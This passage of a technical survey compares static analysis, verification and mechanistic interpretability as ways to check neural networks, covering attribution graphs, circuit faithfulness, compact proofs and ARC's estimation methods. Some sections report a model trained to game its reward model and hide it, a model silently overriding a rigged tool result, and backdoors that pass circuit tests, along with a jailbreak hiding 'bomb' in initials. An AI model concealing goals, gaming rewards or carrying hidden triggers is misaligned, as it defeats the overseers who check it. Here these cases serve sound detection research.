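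3. Calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. The result is an attribution graph, which describes one prompt, whereas the computation graph is the same for all prompts.
4. Remove the minor nodes, label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
5. Suppress or strengthen groups of features in the original model to test whether the graph predicted the effect.

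For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin also operates. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real.

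The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained user can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, although testing it may take longer.

The gaps follow from the five steps. Nobody can interpret an error node. Because the attention weights are copies, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. It also shows only active features, so it can't explain why something failed to happen. In one case, a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, and the model started to comply before it refused. The graph did not show why the refusal came late. The team guessed that the model had not connected the word "bomb"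 with the request to make one. When they strengthened a "make a bomb" feature at that word, the model could refuse immediately, but only if they also let the attention weights change.

Others have worked on these gaps. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method for tracing, without a replacement model, the signals that make an attention head attend to a particular token. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping and labelling, and found groups of features responsible for a successful attempt to get harmful advice from the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

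### Finding a problem that nobody specified

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids the labelling step by translating activations into text. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variation in the vectors.

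The team used this method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model wrote in it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

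Interpretability is most valuable in cases like this. Few people would have thought to write a specification about a user's supposed native language before seeing the behaviour. The explanation was also about meaning, which helped the team find the cause. A label analysis would have shown that the prompt influenced the response.

However, the descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for general themes and for claims that recur at several tokens, which are more often true. Readers can check claims about the text, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is unlikely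 to match the model's real computation, but nobody can rule out that it does.

### Point by point

| | Static analysis | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every input within the stated assumptions | The inputs that somebody examined |
| Trained weights | Needed only for behavioural properties | Always needed |
| Property named in advance | Yes | No, a researcher can start from a puzzling answer |
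| Size of model | Billions of parameters for structural properties; image classifiers and small Transformers for useful value bounds | Large commercial models, but only part of what they compute |
| Typical error | A false alarm | A plausible but wrong explanation |

The main argument for static analysis, given in the first row, is that a sound analysis covers every input within its assumptions. This matters most against an attacker, who can search for a harmful input that testers missed. If a certificate is correct, no such input exists. The certificate also doesn't depend on whether an analyst chose good examples or named a feature correctly.

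Interpretability provides much weaker evidence than a certificate does that a problem is absent. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because the method could easily have missed the important computation. Barez and colleagues nevertheless say that proving a model lacks a capability is one of the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Current mechanistic methods are far from being able to provide such a proof.

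A false alarm from static analysis leads an engineer to investigate a problem that doesn't exist or make an unnecessary change. A plausible but wrong mechanistic explanation doesn't prompt an investigation, and may lead people to stop looking. Static analysis can mislead in the same way when a bug in the verifier or a false assumption produces a wrong certificate, but then there is a specific proof or assumption to check.

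### Four questions put to both

If the Batch Isolation Checker certifies a graph, users in the same batch cannot affect each other's outputs, for all inputs of the checked shapes and under the checker's assumptions. An interpretability researcher could test for leaks by replacing one user's activations and watching another user's output. A change would reveal a leak, but seeing no change would be weak evidence of isolation, since some leaks, such as the one through dynamic quantization, appear only for certain values. Interpreting the model's features wouldn't help either, because isolation doesn't depend on what anyone's text means.

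A bound on opaque serial depth limits how long a chain of unwritten computation can be, but doesn't show what the model uses that computation for. Lindsey and colleagues found direct evidence of planning when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model's preferred ending, it wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit".

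The team found such features in about half the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned the ending, or the method may have missed the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time.

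They also found unwritten reasoning when the model had to use a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The agreement between the two methods strengthens the evidence, although both rely on models trained to imitate or reconstruct the original model's activations.

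Static analysis can rule out hidden triggers that would break a stated property, such as the one that copied data between users. It can't rule out a trigger that only causes wrong answers unless someone can specify the right ones. An attribution graph shows only the features active on one prompt, so it may miss the parts of a backdoor that stay inactive until the trigger appears.

Interpretability methods have worked better on hidden objectives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent using the new method could identify the underlying motive without access to the training data, while an agent using an older method for finding features did not do so reliably. But Lindsey and colleagues had found that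 features for this motive were active in every conversation with the model, which makes the motive much easier to find than a trigger. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer covered particular habits but not the motive behind them.

The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues about undetectable backdoors applies to both approaches. For their networks with one hidden layer, it covers every polynomial-time test, including interpretability methods.

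When a model refuses a request, labels show that the whole prompt may have influenced the refusal, which is true of almost any answer. Attribution graphs are much more informative. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a bomb, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for dangerous weapon requests. These activate features for harmful requests in general, which lead to the refusal.

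The model also declines questions when it lacks the facts, but through a different mechanism. "Can't answer" features are active by default in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar people suppress them. The model therefore names Michael Jordan's sport when asked, but replies with an apology when asked about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the team strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin case, the model named a seemingly random sport. The team had to change the features far beyond their usual strength to get this result, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

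### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations of a model can both look convincing even when they can't both be right. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams who gave seemingly valid explanations of how the same model performed the same algorithmic task, but described incompatible mechanisms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require an explanation to concern the model itself, refer to real parts of it, give a step-by-step causal account and make predictions that could turn out false. Among explanations that qualify, they prefer those that are simple, keep working on new data and are hard to vary. They define the last criterion with the score

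hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability that the explanation E gives to the observations and k(E) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Suppose a researcher adds a special exception that improves the first term by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to describe. The score falls by 7, so the exception isn't worth adding. If it improved the first term by 20 bits, the original explanation would have been missing something.

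*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions that are easier to check. The explanation must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for those interventions. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for having some of its activations replaced with zeros or averages, so many circuit experiments fail the second condition.

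### How faithful the circuits are

Two papers from autumn 2026 question the usual tests of circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) examines a well-studied task in the smallest version of GPT-2. Given a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". The paper compares a circuit worked out by hand with several found by automated methods. When average values replaced the activations outside each circuit, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

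The test allows only the two names as answers, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's error gives the correct name. The circuits do this on most of the prompts that the model gets wrong. They describe how the model reaches correct answers but leave out much of what causes its errors.

Part of the gap may arise because models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, so a slight disturbance can change the result. Comparing errors with equally close correct answers narrowed the gap on several multiple-choice tests, but a gap remained for every circuit on the name task. Zhang and colleagues also located much of the missing computation in 63 combinations of attention heads and token positions, which they restored to the handmade circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its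 agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examine the scores that researchers use to choose between circuits. A common score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the model's. Geng and colleagues compared how well pairs of equal-sized circuits reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. For circuits from four automated methods, the circuit with the better score reproduced that behaviour less well in 13.2–24.4% of pairs.

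They blame the replaced signals, which give the remaining parts inputs they would not normally receive. A circuit can score well because it happens to work well on these inputs. In a task where the model completes a range of years with a later year, the score ranked the wrong circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs of artificially altered circuits when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when the replacements were zeros. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 wrong rankings, though the team had selected these 100 from the most persistent ones. Their measure of which circuit is better has a similar weakness, because it also replaces the signals outside the circuit.

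Circuits can also be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which one automated method found markedly different circuits after researchers paraphrased the prompts. According to *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), several circuits can preserve the same behaviour equally well. However, the same paper mentions a finding that the coarse structure of circuits stays consistent during training and across model sizes.

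Barez and colleagues accept that explanations are often incomplete and that the methods scale poorly, but call these problems "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". They expect progress from better units of analysis, faster ways to find circuits and more reliable interventions. The restored attention heads support this view, since a better search recovered most of the missing errors. But that result comes from a simple task in a small 2019 model, and a better search helps less when the wrong circuit can score higher than the right one.

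### Two common claims

Information flow in a graph doesn't by itself explain how a network computes its answer, though people sometimes treat it as an explanation. In the example with Anna and Tom, an analysis of labels shows that both names can reach the answer, but not which name the model will output or that it selects the one that appears only once. Even a complete map of the flow would not be enough, because the networks y = x₁ − x₂ and y = x₂ − x₁ have the same flow, but their outputs are always negatives of each other. However, if no path leads from an input to an output, the absence of flow does explain why changing that input has no effect on the output.

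Knowing what the flowing information means is only part of an explanation. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes methods that find the variables a model stores from those that find the algorithm that computes them. The method under review is of the first kind. It estimates which words an internal value would make the model more likely to write later, so it may show that a model represents "seven" without showing that the model added 3 and 4 to get it. The reviewer considers the method useful for suggesting hypotheses but expects it to miss some concepts and report others wrongly. A commenter tested whether it could detect when a model followed hints without saying so. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only weighs the words in the transcript, and the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

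The other claim, that an explanation of a circuit guarantees the model's behaviour, is false. The backdoored digit network from earlier is a counterexample. Its detector d switches the output from the honest network f to the attacker's scores when the trigger appears. Suppose a researcher studies the network using only ordinary images and proposes f as the circuit. On all of these images d is zero, so replacing it with zero, its average or its value for another image changes nothing, and the circuit passes every test. The explanation is correct for every image the researcher tried, but an image with the trigger still gets whatever answer the attacker chose.

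An explanation of a circuit becomes a guarantee only if someone proves a bound on how much the rest of the network can change the output, for every input in a stated set. If the rest of the network can change each class score by at most 1, and the circuit's top score leads the others by more than 2, the full network gives the same answer as the circuit. Researchers working on compact proofs and verified circuits aim to establish bounds of this kind.

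## Proofs built from circuits

An analyst can prove how often a network gives the right answer by running it on every possible input. This requires no understanding of the network, but it usually takes far too long. An analyst who knows how the network works can skip most of the inputs if a theorem covers the skipped ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on very small Transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

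### Compact proofs

Each Transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has 8,320 weights and a single attention layer with one head. The team trained 151 of these models from different random seeds. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

All the models learned nearly the same method. The attention score of a number depends almost entirely on its size and rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39. The head then copies whatever it attends to. For the input 10, 25, 40, 38, the number 40 gets about 92% of the attention and 38 gets nearly all the rest, so the model outputs 40.

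A compact proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights, and a theorem that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The theorem is short, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They wrote 102 such programs, including these:

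| Proof | How it treats the inputs | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the model on all of them | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Checks simplified inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also treats all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on a theorem about models with one attention layer. Each input has a set of simpler inputs, which keep its largest and last numbers and fill the other places with copies of those two or of one other number from the input. If the model is right on all of these simpler inputs, it is right on the original. For 10, 25, 40, 38, the simpler inputs include 10, 10, 40, 38 and 25, 25, 40, 38. There are only 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number and a smaller third one. The bound is below the true accuracy because the model may fail on a simpler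 input but still get the original right.

The sub-cubic proof does not check all these combinations. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so the program assumes that each of them is as harmful as the worst one. It also bounds parts of the calculation separately, which can make the overall bound much looser. For example, let f = 10y and g = z − 10y, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. Their sum is z, which is never below −1, but the separate minimums are 0 and −11. If the analyst first moves −10y, the average of g over z, from g to f, the minimums become 0 and −1, and the bound is exact. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%.

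A compact proof in effect replaces the unexplained parts of the model with whatever values do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. Unlike the results of the usual circuit tests, the proof's conclusion doesn't depend on which replacement the researcher chose.

To measure how much understanding a proof uses, the team counted the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour given the proof's assumptions. Brute force leaves 2^30 numbers unexplained, because each of the 2^24 inputs produces 64 scores. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14 and the sub-cubic one about 2^13. Shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained.

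A more accurate explanation also gave a better bound for the same length of proof. Some of the sub-cubic proofs treat attention scores as depending only on a number's size. The more closely a model fit this description, the higher the accuracy that could be proved for it. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

### Small errors that add up

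The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole table with a simple pattern and lose little accuracy. But when they simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of the four errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

The same problem affects any sum of unexplained terms. Suppose 10,000 terms each contribute an error of 0.001, with unknown signs. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1, but anyone proving a bound has to allow for 10. The next layer may magnify this allowance. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, in which case better interpretability would not solve the problem.

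A bound on average accuracy also does little to rule out rare failures. With a bound of 95.31%, the model could still be wrong on about 787,000 inputs, and an attacker needs only one of them as a trigger.

Compact proofs are more immediately useful for comparing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies them to networks that learned to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations of a cube. The paper turns its own explanation and an earlier one into proofs. Its own gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs, which supports its argument that the earlier one was incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a way to evaluate any step-by-step causal explanation, because the method favors explanations that are accurate and simple.

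### Circuits that agree with the model throughout a region

A circuit that matches the model on a thousand images may stop matching it when a few pixels change slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural network verifiers to find circuits for which this cannot happen. Let G be the whole model, C the circuit and δ the largest difference in output that the analyst will accept. They define two guarantees:

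- A circuit is input-robust if |C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a stated region. The activations outside the circuit stay fixed, for example at zero.
- A circuit is patching-robust if |C(x, a) − G(x)| ≤ δ for a given input x and every set of outside activations a that the model can produce on inputs in a stated region.

Suppose the circuit is the first ReLU alone in the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the second ReLU outputs zero, so the circuit matches the model exactly. It still matches if each input may change by up to 0.2. If each may change by up to 0.6, the circuit's output can differ from the model's by as much as 0.2, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. The two disagree in only about 1/36 of this larger region, so a handful of random samples would probably miss the disagreement.

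The patching region also matters. Within 0.2 of the original input, the second ReLU always outputs zero, so patching in any value it takes there changes nothing. Across the whole square, its output can be as high as 2, and patching in that value would change y by 2.

A standard verifier examines one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, much as two copies of a graph can be used to prove non-interference. To check input-robustness, they feed the same input to the model and the circuit and use the verifier to try to prove that the outputs differ by at most δ. To check patching-robustness, they give the circuit the fixed input x and the full model a varying input z, and copy the activations of the model's components outside the circuit into the circuit's half.

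### Four meanings of "minimal"

The whole model trivially agrees with itself, so a useful circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards, using a toy model with inputs x₁ and x₂ that are each 0 or 1. It combines six components with exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

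Equal terms cancel, so the model's output is always x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it gives this output for all inputs.

| Standard | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
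| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

In the second example, removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful. In the third example, removing any component or group of components breaks the circuit, yet it is twice as large as the smallest circuit.

The simplest search starts with the whole model and tries each component in turn, removing it if the rest still passes the test. The search can stop too early, because a circuit may fail after one removal and pass again after another. This cannot happen if adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that testing for both kinds of robustness together has this property under certain conditions, including that the patching region contains the input region. When those conditions hold, a single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit.

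One way to look for the smallest faithful circuit is to find groups of components such that every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each group, and then compute the smallest set that meets this requirement. No faithful circuit can have fewer components than this set, so if the set is itself faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit.

Even a minimal circuit may not be the only explanation. In the toy model, one circuit uses v₁, which reads x₂ directly, and another uses v₂ and v₄, which bring in x₁ and then cancel it. Both circuits are faithful for every input, and the proof doesn't show which one better describes how the model works.

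### The cost of certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on small image classifiers of the kind used in VNN-COMP, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The components were neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other images. They compared certified circuits with circuits chosen by testing sample inputs:

| Images | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
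|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet, for guiding aircraft on the ground | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits agree throughout the region, because the search keeps only circuits that pass verification. Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit. The certified search took longer, but its circuits were much more reliable and had about one to three more components.

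Circuits chosen by replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros were patching-robust in 38–58% of cases, compared with 33–63% when the activations were replaced with averages. Certifying patching-robustness took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit.

These guarantees apply only near the chosen images, so they would not cover a backdoor trigger that turns several black pixels white.

*Certified Circuits* guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. The method repeats the search on random subsets of the data and leaves components undecided when their status is too uncertain. However, a stable search can still return a wrong explanation every time.

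### From one prompt to its neighbourhood

Proving a fact about a single attention head requires less than proving that a whole circuit matches the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2's next token, also covers where the model's heads attend. Its method can certify that the same token always receives the most attention, that a chosen group of tokens receives at least a certain share, or that the concentration of attention stays within a certain range.

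The team used the first of these to re-examine a 2023 finding by Wang and colleagues, who identified heads 1 and 10 in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 as duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second appearance of a word to the first. In the earlier example with Anna and Tom, such a head would attend from the second "Tom" to the first. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts of this kind, allowing every number in the embeddings to change by up to a set radius.

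| | Attends as expected on the original prompt | Target certified, radius 0.0005 | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 60% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Head 10 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0% |

The original finding holds much more firmly for head 10 than for head 1. A failed certificate doesn't prove that attention changes, but in the first layer the method's success rates are close to the upper limits found by searching for counterexamples. These results also don't use the sampled error term that weakens the certificates for later layers and for the next token.

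The neighbourhoods are tiny. A radius of 0.001 is about 3% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificate covers no prompt except the original. It shows that the head's target doesn't depend on very small numerical details, but not that the head detects duplicates in general.

A head can also be stable without being important. Heads 3 and 4 together kept their targets on 54 of the 60 prompts at radius 0.002, although Wang and colleagues had not identified either as a duplicate-token head. In a separate test on a model with 1,218 weights and two heads, the head with the more stable attention was less useful. Its target hardly changed with the input, but the task required finding a repeated token. Over 20 random seeds, keeping the more responsive head gave 84.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5% for a standard rule based on gradients.

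### How far these methods are from production models

Combining explanation with proof removes some weaknesses of each. The proof covers inputs that the researcher never tried, and the explanation helps the researcher find a shorter proof or a more specific property to check. But the researcher still has to state the property and the input region in advance, and a certificate that 19 filters reproduce a classifier's output doesn't explain what any of those filters represents.

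None of these methods has certified a circuit in a production language model. Compact proofs have covered models with thousands of weights, and certified circuits have covered small image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, but they estimated errors from samples in all their results except those on first-layer attention. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale as verifiers improve, but faster verifiers alone would not stop small errors from adding up across many layers.

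### Estimates in place of worst-case proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is developing such methods using heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason not to. For the 10,000 errors of 0.001, a heuristic estimate of the total would be about 0.1, instead of the worst case of 10. That estimate would be wrong if the errors all had the same sign.

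The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants these estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it admits it cannot define precisely. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), it gives the working rule that an analyst must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. For example, suppose each number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and we want to estimate the average score. If 100 numbers have a total score of 10, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 10/100, or 0.1. A mechanistic estimate treats the unchecked scores as cancelling out, which gives 10/2^30, or almost zero. According to ARC, the assumption that the scores are independent would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed.

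This approach could be most useful for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Competing with sampling* considers an output that occurs only if three independent conditions hold. If each holds for one input in a million, all three hold for one in 10^18. Random testing would need about 10^18 samples to estimate this probability, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, using about 3 million samples. The explanation of this structure doesn't have to be readable by people, so ARC's aim differs from that of most interpretability research.

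### Propagating a distribution through a network

ARC's main result so far concerns the average output of a network with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks made of dense layers like those in the digit network. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution at each layer in turn. This resembles abstract interpretation, but it tracks a description of a distribution instead of an interval, and its transfer rules are approximate and do not guarantee a bound.

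In the earlier two-ReLU network, for example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both normal with variance 2. The average of the ReLU of each is 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the average of y is about 1.13. This calculation is exact and uses no samples. Interval analysis would give no upper bound, because normally distributed inputs can be arbitrarily large.

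After a ReLU, the values are no longer normally distributed, so the method also needs to describe how they deviate from a normal distribution. It uses cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariances. The third and higher cumulants capture the deviation, since they are zero for a normal distribution. Tracking more of them improves the estimate but takes more computation.

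For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling needs about n²/ε² operations to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs about n/ε². The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a sufficiently small target error. It guarantees an advantage over sampling only for sufficiently wide networks, and the number of operations grows faster with depth than it does for sampling.

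*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also tests the method on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. It also sometimes estimated rare-event probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure with similar compute, with a relative error below 30%. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimised the code for real hardware. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve these estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

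The same estimates can guide training. Wu and colleagues trained one network to imitate another by minimising an estimate of the difference between them, rather than the difference measured on examples. This worked, though no better than ordinary training. In principle, the method could train a model to avoid a dangerous event too rare to appear in any training batch.

### The step to trained networks

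These estimators depend on the weights being random. Training creates relationships between neurons, and a few of these can matter more than all the statistics the method tracks. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about such relationships and update it after every training step. ARC worked on trained models before moving to random networks to develop the theory. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reports that methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. As of June 2026, ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate.

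Someone could also hide the structure deliberately. For example, the secret key to the backdoored cosine network flips all of its terms at once, which an estimator that treats the terms as unrelated would miss. ARC acknowledges that an adversary might scramble a model so thoroughly that nobody could analyse the finished weights, and plans to record structure as it forms during training. That could help a developer who controls the training, but not a customer who downloads a model from a stranger.

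Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in August 2026, writes in *returning to arc* that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems but still can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks an explanation very likely exists, but gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is practical. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
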